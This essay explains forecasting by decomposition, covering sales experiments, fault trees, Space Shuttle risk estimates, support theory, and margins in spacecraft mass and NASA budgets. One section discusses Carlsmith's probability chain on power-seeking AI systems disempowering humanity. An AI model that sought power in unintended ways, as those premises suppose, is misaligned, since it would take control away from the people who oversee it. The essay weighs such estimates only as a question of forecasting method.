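| Changes opposite, noise together | 70.9 | 86.3 | 92.4 to 95.9 |

The figures are average errors in units sold. The last column has ranges because the researchers tried three arrangements: one person forecast both products, two people forecast one each, or one person forecast both and could see the implied total.

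Two biases explain most of the pattern. The first is random judgment error. People's forecasts vary randomly, and they vary more when the sales history does, perhaps because people want their forecasts to look like the data. When two products take sales from each other, each history is jagged but the total is smooth. People who forecast that total directly made random errors with a standard deviation of 12, compared with 68 to 83 for the sums of separate forecasts. When both products rise and fall together, the total is more jagged than either history, and adding up separate forecasts works better.

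The second bias, which Kremer and colleagues call "tunnel vision", is ignoring the other product when forecasting one. Suppose that lasting changes affect both products in the same way, while noise pushes them in opposite directions. If both products sell more than expected in the same month, the increase will probably last. An ideal forecaster would then move the forecast of the total by 98% of the latest error. People who forecast the products one at a time moved by about 70%. They also moved by 63 to 71% when the ideal response was 15%. People who saw only the total adjusted better, moving by 82% when the ideal was 98% and by 42% when it was 15%.

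Professional forecasters showed the same bias as students. The researchers tested 23 forecasters from a Fortune 500 company in the two conditions where the other product carries useful information, and gave them a statistical forecast for each series. In one condition, their average error was 59 for direct forecasts and 67 for sums of separate forecasts. In the other, the errors were 84 and 95.

This favors judging the total directly when the parts are substitutes and adding up the parts when the same causes drive them all. However, the experiment used correlations of 0.95 and −0.95, which are stronger than most real products would show. The participants also knew only the products' past sales. A sales manager might know that one customer is about to place a large order, which is easier to use in a forecast of the parts.

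### Sales forecasts at a chemical manufacturer

A multinational maker of agricultural chemicals tried to collect that kind of knowledge. *Demand Forecasts in Organizational Planning*, an account in Strategic Finance by the researchers who studied the change, describes the new system. Sales managers had been giving production planners a single figure for each product. Under the new system, they separated fairly predictable demand, such as repeat orders, from demand that depended on events such as bad weather or a competitor's move. For each event, they gave a probability, a date and the expected effect on sales. Events they judged 90% likely went into the official forecast. Planners could also see events with a probability between 60% and 90%, but did not build them into production plans.

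*The Folly of Forecasting*, the resulting paper in *The Accounting Review* (2021), reports that forecast errors were smaller on average after the change. Stocks of finished goods also fell, without an increase in costly revisions to production plans. The benefits were concentrated in products that were hard to forecast.

Forecasts may have improved because managers thought more clearly, but also because they exaggerated less. Sales managers had an incentive to exaggerate demand so that the factory would make plenty of what they hoped to sell, and exaggeration is harder to hide when a planner can see each source of demand. Overforecasting declined, except for products with limited production capacity, where managers had the most to gain from asking for too much. The American Accounting Association's *Summary of Paper* says the new system did not improve forecasts for those products.

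This was a before-and-after comparison at one company, so other changes at the same time may have contributed. A controlled experiment by Webby, O'Connor and Edmundson gives some support to splitting demand by event. *Judgmental forecasting* (Lawrence, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006) reports that when several special events disturbed a series at once, people in the experiment forecast more accurately if they estimated the effect of each event separately.

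### Separating the current level from future change

A forecast of next year's sales can be wrong because the forecaster misjudges growth or because this year's figure is wrong. In 1968 the US Department of Commerce estimated that year's hotel and motel sales at $7.3 billion. It revised the figure to $7.6 billion, then to $7.1 billion, and by 1971 to $6.5 billion. Judged by the 1971 figure, a forecast that applied the correct growth rate to the first estimate would still have been about 12% too high.

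Tessier and Armstrong (2015), in *Decomposition of Time-Series by Level and Change*, tested in this market whether estimating the current level separately helps. The government's preliminary estimates for 1965 to 1970 differed from the final ones by 10.5% on average. Tessier and Armstrong built a statistical model that estimated current sales from population, corporate profits, room rates, travel and aircraft speed. Averaging its results with the preliminary estimates cut the error to 4.4%.

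They then forecast sales up to seven years ahead from both starting points. With one model of future change, the better starting point reduced the average error from 15.4% to 11.0%, a cut of 29%. With a simpler model that extended past growth, it reduced the error from 11.2% to 6.2%, a cut of 45%.

Both sets of forecasts applied a forecast of change to a starting level, so the gain came from measuring that level better. This makes the comparison an imperfect test of decomposition, and it didn't involve human judges. The 28 forecasts also cover the same few years of one industry. Still, economists have found large errors from the same source elsewhere. Tessier and Armstrong cite a 1969 estimate that mistakes about the starting level caused 40% of the error in one-year forecasts of US national product.

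A series can also be split by the forces acting on it. More driving, for example, increases the number of car accidents, while safer cars reduce it. Armstrong, Collopy and Yokum (2005), in *Decomposition by Causal Forces*, tested this on 12 annual series, including accidents, computer sales and cigarette production. They expected splitting to help only if the forces on each component all pushed it in the same direction and each component was fairly easy to forecast. Splitting cut the typical error by more than half for the nine series that at least partly met these conditions, and made little difference for the other three. These were also statistical forecasts, but the condition that components be fairly easy to forecast is much the same as the one that separated the wheat case from the Argentine immigrants case.

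### How good is the evidence?

Tessier and Armstrong cite a review by Armstrong, Green and Graefe that found 16 earlier studies of decomposition. Decomposition improved accuracy in all 16, and it reduced error by an average of 35% in the eight that measured the improvement. These results probably make decomposition look safer than it is, because an average over a whole study can hide individual failures. MacGregor and Armstrong, for example, found that decomposition made estimates less accurate for three of their four small quantities. Armstrong also co-wrote the review and several of the experiments described here, so the evidence is less independent than it appears from the count of 16 studies.

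Lawrence and colleagues were more skeptical. In their review of 25 years of research, they found surprisingly few studies that had compared decomposed forecasts with those of a control group that judged the whole. Besides the experiment on special events, they described one in which people did better by estimating a series' trend, seasonal pattern and random component separately. Many other proposals rested on "an act of faith" that smaller tasks must lead to better answers, or on the fact that a decomposed forecast leaves a record others can check, which is useful but doesn't make the forecast more accurate.

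They also repeat a warning from Goodwin and Wright's *Improving judgmental time series forecasting* (1993) that decomposition can reduce accuracy when the parts are more complex or less familiar than the whole, or when making many separate judgments tires people out. For example, a shopkeeper may have a good sense of a week's takings without ever having thought about the number of customers or the average purchase.

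Controlled tests from 2024 to 2026 are scarce, and there seem to be even fewer on language models used as forecasters. The results with students may not apply to models. People benefited partly because they avoided estimating unfamiliar numbers, but a model may have memorized a figure such as the area of the United States. A fair test would also be harder to set up with models. In 1975, few of the students who answered directly wrote down any calculations, but a model will often split a question into parts without being asked. Asking it for the parts also tends to make it reason for longer, so an improvement could come from the extra reasoning rather than the decomposition.

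## What happens when a broad outcome is computed from a chain of probabilities?

Forecasters can split an event into steps, much as they split a quantity into factors. To estimate the chance that a new drug reaches pharmacies within ten years, someone might estimate the chances that it works in animals, that it works in people and that regulators approve it, then multiply the three. Working out how success at one step should change the probability of the next is much harder than the arithmetic.

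### The chain rule

For any three events,

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

where P(B given A) is the probability of B in the cases where A happens. This chain rule is exact, and it extends to any number of steps. Forecasters get wrong answers from it when they put in the wrong numbers, most often by using the plain probability of B where the rule needs the probability of B given A.

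Suppose a design has to pass six tests. There is a 50% chance that the design is sound, in which case it has a 90% chance of passing each test. If it is flawed, it has a 10% chance of passing each one. Nobody knows in advance which is true, so every test looks like a 50% chance when considered alone, and multiplying the six figures gives 0.5⁶ = 1.6%. The true probability is the average of the two cases:

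½ × 0.9⁶ + ½ × 0.1⁶ = 26.6%

| Test | Considered alone | Given that the design passed all earlier tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 50% | 82% |
| 3 | 50% | 89% |
| 4 to 6 | 50% | 90% each |
| **All six** | **1.6%** | **26.6%** |

Passing the first test raises the chance that the design is sound from 50% to 90%. The chance of passing the second is therefore 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%. If the design keeps passing, it is almost certainly sound by the fourth test.

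A forecaster who knows all this can still update too little. Someone who uses 50% for the first test and 70% for each of the others gets 8.4%, less than a third of the right answer.

Success at one step can also make success at a later step less likely. If a company's early success makes a lawsuit from its rivals more likely, multiplying the unconditional probabilities will overstate its chance of final success.

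### Fault trees

Engineers often work backwards from a failure to its causes. A fault tree has the failure at the top and branches down to faults in single components. At an OR gate, any one of the causes below is enough, while an AND gate requires all of them. The University of Nottingham's *Fault Tree Analysis* defines a minimal cut set as a list of component failures that is just sufficient to make the whole system fail.

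Suppose a gas alarm has two detectors and one computer, and fails if the computer fails or if both detectors fail. It has two minimal cut sets: the computer alone, and the pair of detectors. If the computer fails on 0.1% of the occasions when it is needed and each detector fails on 1%, independent failures give a total of about

0.1% + (1% × 1%) = 0.11%

Now suppose that one in ten of each detector's failures has a cause that disables both, such as a technician calibrating them with the same faulty instrument. Both detectors then fail on about 0.11% of occasions instead of 0.01%, and the alarm's total failure rate nearly doubles, to 0.21%. Engineers call this common-cause failure. As in the six-test problem, a shared cause makes a combination of events much more likely than it would be if the events were independent.

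A probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) usually combines fault trees with event trees. An event tree runs forwards from an initial fault, and each branch's probability depends on what has already happened.

### The Space Shuttle

The physicist Richard Feynman examined NASA's estimates of the Shuttle's risk for the presidential commission on the January 1986 loss of the Space Shuttle Challenger. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, he reported that working engineers put the chance of losing a Shuttle and its crew at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. If the managers had been right, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for about 300 years and expected to lose only one.

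The record of earlier rockets made the managers' figure look implausible. Of nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, 121 had failed, or about 1 in 24. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was more reasonable for mature designs, and that great care might bring the rate below 1 in 100. Each Shuttle used two such rockets, so even a failure rate of 1 in 100 for each would mean about 1 in 50 for the pair. NASA officials replied that these were unmanned rockets, and that for a crewed vehicle "the probability of mission success is necessarily very close to 1.0".

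Estimates of the chance of failure also varied widely for the Shuttle's main engines alone. NASA management claimed 1 in 100,000, the manufacturer's engineers 1 in 10,000, engineers at NASA's Marshall center 1 in 300, and an independent consultant 1 or 2 in 100. Feynman worked from the operating record. The engines had run for about 250,000 seconds with perhaps 16 serious failures, only three of them in the second half. He guessed that the next 250,000 seconds would bring at least one new surprise. Each engine runs for about 500 seconds per mission, so the chance of a new surprise was about 1 in 500 per engine per mission, not counting the known problems that engineers hadn't solved.

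NASA later built a full PRA, with contributions from almost 200 engineers, astronauts, analysts and managers. Hamlin, Canga and colleagues, in *2009 Space Shuttle Probabilistic Risk Assessment Overview*, report a risk of 1 in 85 per mission, with a 90% range from 1 in 59 to 1 in 123. The risk of losing the Shuttle was 1 in 288 during ascent, 1 in 492 in orbit and 1 in 159 during entry, which add up to 1 in 85. (With risks this small, adding them gives almost the same answer as multiplying the chances of surviving each phase.)

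The phases were far from independent. Only 14% of the risk began during entry, but 53% of the losses would happen then. The Shuttle Columbia was lost this way in 2003, when hot gas entered its wing during reentry through a hole made by insulating foam at launch. An estimate of entry risk that ignored events during ascent and in orbit would have missed most of it.

| Estimate | Chance of losing a Shuttle per flight |
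|---|---|
| NASA managers, reported by Feynman | 1 in 100,000 |
| Wiggins analysis | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| 1998 limited PRA | 1 in 234 |
| Working engineers, reported by Feynman | about 1 in 100 |
| 2009 PRA | 1 in 85 |
| PRA presented in 2006 | 1 in 67 |
| Weatherwax analysis | 1 in 35 |
| *Flight record: 2 losses in 135 missions* | *1 in 68* |

Two losses are too few to show which of the middle estimates was best. A constant risk anywhere from about 1 in 20 to 1 in 380 would be reasonably consistent with the record. The managers' figure of 1 in 100,000 is hard to reconcile with it, because at that risk the chance of losing two or more Shuttles in 135 flights is about one in a million.

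Hamlin and colleagues note that their 1 in 85 agrees well with the flight record, which then stood at two losses in 129 missions. But they built the model with knowledge of both accidents, which makes the agreement a weaker test. Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett (2014), in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, drew on a study that applied NASA's model to earlier flights, and give the risk on the first flight as 1 in 12. They estimate that the risk just before Challenger's last flight was about five times what a detailed PRA would have found at the time. Most of the difference came from the two dangers that later destroyed Challenger and Columbia. IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* lists greater use of PRA in design among the lessons of the accident. Greater use might well have helped, but by Benjamin and colleagues' estimate, even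 a detailed PRA would have found only about a fifth of the risk.

A run of successful flights did not help much in estimating the Shuttle's risk either. If each flight had a 1 in 12 risk of failure, there was still a 12% chance of 24 safe flights in a row. Hamlin (2011), in *Shuttle Risk Progression*, found that the risk barely fell over the first 25 flights, because nobody had dealt with its main causes, and that it improved significantly only after events like the two accidents. One warning came on an earlier flight, when hot gas eroded a rubber seal to a depth of a third of its radius. Officials described this as a safety factor of three, although the engineers had designed the seal not to erode at all.

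### Missing branches and split branches

A fault tree can't assign a probability to a cause that nobody put in it. The Reactor Safety Study, the first full modern PRA, predicted one core melt per 20,000 years of operation for an American commercial reactor. By 2014, the world's commercial reactors had suffered three core melts in about 15,000 reactor-years, or one per 5,000. Benjamin and colleagues argue that only Fukushima came from a risk the study had covered. Three Mile Island became a core melt mainly because the control room's instruments were inadequate, a cause the study had left out, and Chernobyl began with operators' actions that risk analyses of the time did not include. Counting Fukushima alone gives one core melt per 15,000 reactor-years, which is close to the prediction. The study may therefore have been fairly accurate about the risks it included, although a single accident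 is weak evidence and the study covered only American reactors.

People who read a fault tree don't seem to notice such gaps. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) asked people to evaluate different versions of a tree for the event "a car fails to start". Someone who blames 30% of failures on the ignition when shown the full tree should move that 30% to "all other problems" when the tree has no ignition branch. But the people in the experiments were "quite insensitive" to what the researchers had left out. Splitting one branch into two also made people think it mattered more, even though the two halves covered the same faults.

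The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler explained effects like this in *Support Theory* (1994). They proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Each description has a level of support, s, which reflects the evidence that comes to mind. The judged probability of a hypothesis H against an alternative A is

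s(H) / (s(H) + s(A))

If "death from an accident" has a support of 3 and "death from any other cause" has a support of 7, people give accidents a probability of 30%. If the question instead lists traffic accidents, drowning, electrocution and any other accident, people think of cases they had overlooked. These four might have supports of 2, 1, 1 and 1, which total 5 and raise the judged probability to 5/12, or 42%. Listing sub-cases of the alternative lowers it. Tversky and Koehler found that people's probabilities for separate sub-cases tend to add up to more than their probability for the whole, and that this happens less when people judge frequencies. It may therefore help to ask how many deaths in 1,000 are accidental.

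### Two chains about AI

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joseph Carlsmith, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, used a chain of probabilities to estimate the risk that AI systems take power from humanity. He set out six premises about what will happen by 2070, each conditional on the ones before it. The premises concern systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or military strategy. These systems also make plans and understand what power would allow them to do.

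| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build systems that wouldn't seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
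| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith asked readers to treat these numbers as very rough. Low and high guesses for the premises gave totals from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about. In May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%.

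Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders (2023) used a much longer chain in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, their entry in an Open Philanthropy essay contest. They estimated the chance of transformative artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2043, meaning AI that can do nearly all valuable human work at human cost or less.

| Step | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent the necessary algorithms | 60% | 60% |
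| AGIs can learn faster than humans | 40% | 24% |
| Running an AGI costs less than $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% | 3.8% |
| Companies build cheap, good robots in large numbers | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and electricity grows massively | 46% | 1.1% |
| Human regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% | 0.74% |
| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% | 0.67% |
| Wars don't derail progress | 70% | 0.47% |
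| Pandemics don't derail progress | 90% | 0.42% |
| Severe depressions don't derail progress | 95% | 0.40% |

The contest's judges had given probabilities between about 10% and 45% for AGI by the same date, so the chain's result was at least 25 times lower. No single step accounts for the difference. Raising the cost step from 16% to 100% would raise the total only to 2.5%, and removing all five risks of delay would raise it to 1.1%. Multiplying ten equal probabilities gives 0.4% if each is 58%, 10% if each is 79%, and 25% if each is 87%.

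Part of the gap may come from different readings of the target. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders took the contest's definition to mean systems already deployed at scale, including robots for physical work. A judge who pictured a laboratory demonstration would have been forecasting a milestone that is much easier to reach.

### The multiple-stage objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, argues that chains like these tend to make an event look much less likely than it is. He calls this the "multiple stage fallacy". Jeff Kaufman quotes the objection in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016). It has three parts:

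1. People multiply unconditional probabilities, or they try to condition on the earlier steps and don't update far enough. Imagining a surprising success changes people's minds less than seeing one.
2. People overlook other routes to the outcome, so some of the listed steps aren't really necessary.
3. People avoid very high and very low probabilities, so a long enough list of steps can make anything look unlikely. A motivated skeptic will be tempted to add more steps.

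One of Yudkowsky's examples was Nate Silver's analysis of the stages at which Donald Trump's campaign for the 2016 Republican nomination could fail. If Trump had already won through March, he would be a much stronger candidate than Silver had imagined beforehand, so Silver should have rated the later stages as easier. *Multiple stages of fallacy* (2023) goes further, claiming that multiplying conditional probabilities, for example to estimate the chance of an AI takeover, systematically gives answers that are too low. Its author was about 75% confident that the essay's claims were largely correct.

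The third problem also arises outside chains of required steps. Ten required steps at 80% each give an 11% chance that all of them happen, while ten independent ways for something to go wrong, at 7% each, give a 52% chance that at least one happens. A forecaster can therefore push the answer in either direction by choosing which list to write.

Carlsmith raised all three problems himself. He agreed that catastrophe could come without all six premises being true, which makes his product a lower bound, and said he would add a percentage point or two for such cases. He also rewrote the argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which again gave about 5%. This is only slight evidence against the objection, because he already knew the six-premise answer and was trying to make the versions agree. He pointed out, too, that a short argument can hide how many conditions must hold.

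Allyn-Feuer and Sanders conceded that a framework with ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds", but denied that they had overlooked other routes or failed to condition each probability on the earlier steps. They have a good case on routes, because their target includes physical work, so AI that replaced every office worker but had no robots wouldn't count. They did condition their estimates, assuming much faster construction of chip factories in a world on its way to AGI. They also raised the chances of war and disruptive regulation in that world, which lowers the total. I think their weakest point is hardware. They doubted that AI would greatly speed up progress in chips, and if that is wrong, the 16% for cost and the 46% for production are both too low.

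### What a chain is good for

The objection is to how people use the chain rule, which is itself a mathematical identity. Kaufman's post was partly a defence of his own chain, which estimated the chance that cryonics, preserving people after death in the hope of reviving them, would work for him. He had used conditional probabilities, saw only one realistic route to revival, and had wanted the answer to be high. He admitted, though, that it is very hard to imagine several successes and fully absorb what they would mean. His first version also had so many categories of "other" that they added up to a 75% chance of failure, which looks a lot like the effect support theory describes.

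Kaufman's best evidence for the method was that people who run sales campaigns routinely estimate the share of customers who get through each stage, and do much better this way than by guessing the final share. But a business can base its estimates on counts of customers at each stage, and no such counts exist for how often civilizations get from AGI algorithms to cheap robots. As with quantities, splitting the problem should help only when the parts are easier to estimate than the whole. There seem to be very few tests of whether multiplying the probabilities of steps predicts yes-or-no events better than a direct estimate does.

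A chain can be useful even if its product isn't accurate, because it shows where two people disagree. Suppose a reader accepts Carlsmith's probabilities for four of the premises but gives 90% to the first, on whether such systems will be possible, and 60% to the third, on whether safe ones will be much harder to build. The reader's total is 10.7%, about twice Carlsmith's 5%. The disagreement over the first premise raises the total by a factor of 1.4 and the disagreement over the third by a factor of 1.5, so they should spend at least as much time discussing safety as discussing the pace of AI progress.

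This works only if both people give conditional probabilities. Two forecasters could agree that each of the six tests has a 50% chance on its own, yet one could arrive at 1.6% for the whole chain and the other at 26.6%, because the second believes the results share a cause. *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world* describes how one person may treat two questions as nearly the same, perhaps because both depend on how competent institutions are, while another sees them as separate.

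The same essay recommends asking what happens if a step fails as well as if it succeeds. In its example, someone directly estimates a 10% chance of an event, then considers a related development and gets a combined estimate of 13%. The essay doesn't give the inputs, but 13% would follow from a 20% chance of the development, a 45% chance of the event if the development happens, and a 5% chance if it doesn't.

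(20% × 45%) + (80% × 5%) = 13%

A plain chain would give 20% × 45% = 9%, because it treats the event as impossible once a step fails. The extra term covers the omitted routes in Yudkowsky's second point. Adding more developments of this kind doesn't necessarily push the answer towards zero, since each new answer is a weighted average of the cases where the development happens and where it doesn't.

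If the chain and the direct estimate still disagree, at least one of them is wrong. Someone whose direct estimate for transformative AGI by 2043 is 10%, but who gets 0.4% from the ten steps, has to resolve a 25-fold difference by raising the probabilities of some steps, adding another route to the outcome, or giving up the 10% estimate.

Forcing the numbers to agree may not improve forecasts much by itself, judging by a test on AI forecasters. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, asked a system built on the language model GPT-5.1 for the probabilities of related events. The answers often broke the rules of probability, for example by not adding up to 100% across outcomes of which exactly one had to happen. Adjusting the numbers to the nearest consistent set removed every contradiction but improved the Brier score by only 2.8%. A second model, trained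 to read the reasoning behind each forecast before adjusting it, improved the score by 9.3%. Without the reasoning, its gain fell to 2.7%. Averaging ten runs of the original system improved the score by 6.6%, so part of the benefit may come from having more forecasts. Yuan and colleagues didn't test long chains, but their results suggest that someone with estimates of 0.4% and 10% should recheck the reasons for each step before settling on a number in between.

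## How wide a margin do engineers and technology forecasters need?

A forecaster with an estimate still has to decide how much to add for error. This matters most when someone has to commit to a number, such as the mass a rocket must lift or the budget a legislature must approve.

### Ten subsystems on one rocket

Suppose a spacecraft has ten subsystems. Engineers expect each to weigh 120 kg, with a standard deviation of 15 kg, so they expect a total of 1,200 kg. They want an 80% chance that the finished spacecraft will be light enough for its rocket. If the errors follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, the rocket's limit has to be 0.842 standard deviations above the expected mass.

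| How the engineers set the limit | Standard deviation of the total | Extra mass | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total, with independent errors | 47 kg | 40 kg | 1,240 kg |
| Total, with a correlation of 0.5 | 111 kg | 94 kg | 1,294 kg |
| Sum of ten separate 80th percentiles | | 126 kg | 1,326 kg |

The first two rows use the variance formula for a sum. In the third, the engineers add up the 80th percentiles of the ten subsystems, 132.6 kg each. That gives the right limit only if the errors have a correlation of 1, so that all the subsystems come out heavy together. If the errors are independent, a limit of 1,326 kg gives a 99.6% chance of success, and the engineers have set aside 86 kg that they could have used for instruments.

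Separate allowances of 12.6 kg take up more mass in total than a shared pool would, yet at least one of the ten subsystems will probably exceed its allowance. Each has an 80% chance of staying within it, but if the errors are independent, the chance that all ten do is only 0.8¹⁰, or 11%. Raising that to 80% without sharing would take about 30 kg per subsystem, or 302 kg in all. A shared pool of 40 kg gives the same 80% chance of covering all ten, because subsystems that come out light leave room for those that come out heavy.

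This is why engineers often hold margin for the whole system. NASA Goddard's *Rules for the Design, Development, Verification, and Operation of Flight Systems* (2025) gives the same reason for keeping a margin for "unknown unknowns" at mission level, where the total margin can be smaller than if every subsystem had its own.

The margin an engineer needs depends on how correlated the errors are. If an instrument gains mass, the structure that carries it may have to be stronger, and the spacecraft may then need larger thrusters. *Resource Management and Contingencies in Aerospace Concurrent Engineering* calls space mission design "the art of compounded compounding" for this reason. An engineer who assumed the errors were independent and kept only 40 kg would probably run out of margin.

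The example also assumes that the estimates are right on average. If the subsystems really average 132 kg, the expected total is 1,320 kg, and even the 94 kg margin will be too small more often than not.

### Spacecraft mass

Spacecraft engineers account for bias and uncertainty in mass estimates separately. They add a mass growth allowance to each item to cover the growth they expect because the design is immature. They can add it item by item because expected values sum correctly however the errors are correlated. Since percentiles don't sum this way, engineers cover the remaining uncertainty with a margin on the total.

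Goddard defines the basic mass as the estimate from the latest design. The predicted mass is the basic mass plus growth allowances. The margin is the difference between the predicted mass and the most mass the rocket or mission can accept, expressed as a percentage of the basic mass. If the ten subsystems each have a basic mass of 100 kg and a growth allowance of 20%, their total predicted mass is 1,200 kg. A margin of 15% of the basic mass adds 150 kg, for a limit of 1,350 kg.

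Goddard requires a margin of more than 15% when a project reviews its requirements, more than 10% at the preliminary design review, more than 5% at the critical design review, and more than 2% just before engineers assemble the whole system. The growth allowances shrink over the same period, as measurements of hardware replace estimates.

The European Space Agency is more cautious in early studies. ESA's *Margin philosophy for science assessment studies* (2012) requires a mass allowance of at least 5% for off-the-shelf equipment, 10% for equipment that needs minor changes and 20% for new designs. It then adds 20% of the total at system level. A new item with an estimated mass of 100 kg therefore counts as 100 × 1.2 × 1.2 = 144 kg. Fuel margins vary even more with how much engineers know. ESA adds 5% to the velocity change needed for an accurately calculated maneuver, and 100% for routine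 orbit maintenance that engineers have not calculated in detail.

These percentages may still be too low. *Satellite Mass Growth* (MacKenzie and Burgess, 2016) compared a standard from the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics (AIAA) with data from 21 military and intelligence satellite contracts since 1980. The table shows the standard's growth allowance for an early design next to the growth that the contract data imply for completely new equipment between contract award and launch.

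| Equipment | AIAA allowance | Follow-on contracts | Demonstrations | Competitive contracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electronics under 5 kg | 30% | 36% | 40% | 69% |
| Electronics over 15 kg | 20% | 20% | 22% | 36% |
| Structures and mechanisms | 25% | 46% | 51% | 89% |
| Solar arrays | 30% | 43% | 47% | 82% |
| Wiring | 60% | 43% | 47% | 82% |

Equipment grew most when companies had competed for the contract. MacKenzie and Burgess suggest that companies with follow-on contracts had experience with similar hardware and less reason to propose an optimistic design to win the work. If so, part of the growth came from bias.

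The comparison is somewhat unfair because the recorded growth includes the effect of changes in requirements, which the allowance isn't meant to cover. Even so, MacKenzie and Burgess concluded that the standard's additional 15% margin for the whole satellite was too small for the worst cases. They also had to exclude 245 of their 1,218 pieces of equipment that didn't appear in both the first and the final design. An allowance on each listed item can't cover equipment that nobody has listed yet, which is another reason to keep some margin for the whole satellite.

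Satellites grew more than the standard provides for, but the standard reserves too large a share of its provision for late growth. At the critical design review, it keeps 40% of the original allowance and margin in reserve, while satellites in a second set of 15 programs had only 25% of their growth left.

### Cost estimates at different stages

Cost engineers similarly widen or narrow their ranges as a design develops. In 1997 AACE International, an association of cost engineers, introduced five classes of estimate for the process industries, such as oil refining and chemicals. The classes range from Class 5, for the least defined projects, to Class 1, for the most defined. Public bodies such as Alberta Infrastructure, a provincial government department in Canada, use related systems.

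EPCLand, an engineering training site, gives the range for a Class 5 estimate as −50% to +100%. A plant that engineers expect to cost $100 million could cost from $50 million to $200 million, a factor of two in either direction. The upper side is wider in dollars because costs can double or triple but can't fall below zero.

CanadaBuys' *Cost Estimate Classification Matrix for the Process Industries* (2021) classifies estimates primarily by how completely the project is defined and secondarily by expected accuracy. A manager therefore can't get a Class 1 estimate by asking for a narrower range, because someone has to complete more of the design first. Two equally complete designs can also need different margins, for instance if one relies on an unproven process.

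### NASA's joint confidence level

NASA's joint confidence level (JCL) is the probability that a project will meet both its cost and schedule targets. If a project has a 70% chance of meeting each target, its chance of meeting both could be anywhere from 40% to 70%. It would be 49% if cost and schedule were independent, but they rarely are, because a late project has to keep paying its staff.

To calculate the JCL, planners link every task in the schedule to its cost. They give each task a range of possible durations, separate the costs that grow with time from those that don't, and add specific risks with their probabilities. They then simulate the project many times on a computer. According to NASA's *JCL Overview Brochure*, each simulation produces a cost and a completion date, and the JCL is the percentage of simulations that meet both targets.

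NASA introduced the joint cost and schedule confidence level (JCL) policy in 2009, according to GAO's *National Aeronautics and Space Administration's Schedule Management Handbook*. *Assessing the Impact of Confidence Levels in Funding and Budgeting* (Bitten and Hunt, 2017) reports that NASA budgets a project at the 70% confidence level but gives its managers only enough for the 50% level. Headquarters keeps the difference and can move it to projects that run over. Before the policy, NASA had typically budgeted at about the 20% level.

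NASA's first policy on probabilistic budgets, in 2006, relied on projects returning money they didn't need. Bitten and Hunt point out that a manager with spare money tends to find a use for it, such as another test. In the ten-subsystem example, this would be like engineers adding parts to a light subsystem until it used up its full allowance. Holding part of the money at headquarters limits this kind of spending.

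The simulation covered 20 years of a portfolio with 11 small, 9 medium and 5 large missions. The last column shows how often a mission exceeded its budget by more than 15% of its development cost, roughly the point at which NASA must notify Congress.

| Budget confidence level | Growth in portfolio cost | Missions over the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 47% | 76% |
| 50% | 22% | 47% |
| 70% | 11% | 23% |
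| 80% | 4% | 13% |

Bitten and Hunt favored the 70% confidence level because it was the highest that left the number of missions launched about the same. With a portfolio of identical missions, the best combination was a budget at 55% and funding at 40%, so the right margin depends on the mix of projects. A program with only one project has no others to borrow from, and NASA's inspector general warned that the agency's confidence levels may not suit such programs.

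The simulation can't show whether the policy worked in practice. *The Efficacy of NASA's JCL Policy* (Prince, 2019) compared 13 missions that had a JCL with 25 that didn't. From the preliminary design review to launch, development costs grew by an average of 28.0% with a JCL and 27.5% without one. Schedules grew by 29.1% and 27.7%. None of the differences was statistically significant, but costs varied so much between missions that the test could have missed a reduction of 20 percentage points in average cost growth.

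NASA's science directorate had more encouraging figures. For the 13 missions Prince compared, costs grew on average by 20.4% from the project's own estimate but by only 4.5% from NASA's commitment to Congress. Adding two more missions raised the averages to 26.0% and 11.6%, mainly because one of them, the Mars Science Laboratory, cost more than twice its original figure.

Both sets of figures could be right, because they are measured against different baselines. NASA sets its commitment after the JCL analysis, so that figure can include a margin that the project's own estimate lacks. Most likely, the policy led NASA to promise more realistic totals but did not make the projects' estimates more accurate. Prince also thought, based on anecdotal evidence, that the policy had encouraged better management.

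Some of the analyses were poor as well. According to a summary on SpaceRef of the inspector general's audit, five of the nine projects that auditors examined closely had significant weaknesses in their scheduling, risk assessment and cost estimates. NASA produced its *High Risk Corrective Action Plan* (2018) in response to further cost and schedule growth in several of its most prominent missions.

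### Forecasting from past overruns

A simulation of this kind includes only the tasks and risks its planners list, with the ranges they choose. *Reference Class Forecasting for Hong Kong's Major Roadworks Projects* (2017) therefore classes it as an "inside view", which is based on the details of the project itself and tends to underestimate its cost. The "outside view" is based on how similar projects turned out.

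*From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2013) repeats a story the psychologist Daniel Kahneman told about a team he was on that was writing a school curriculum. Its members expected to finish in 18 to 30 months, but the team took eight years. After the members had made their forecasts, Kahneman asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had done. The expert recalled that about 40% had never finished and the others had taken seven to ten years. He had known this when he made his own forecast, yet it was as optimistic as everyone else's.

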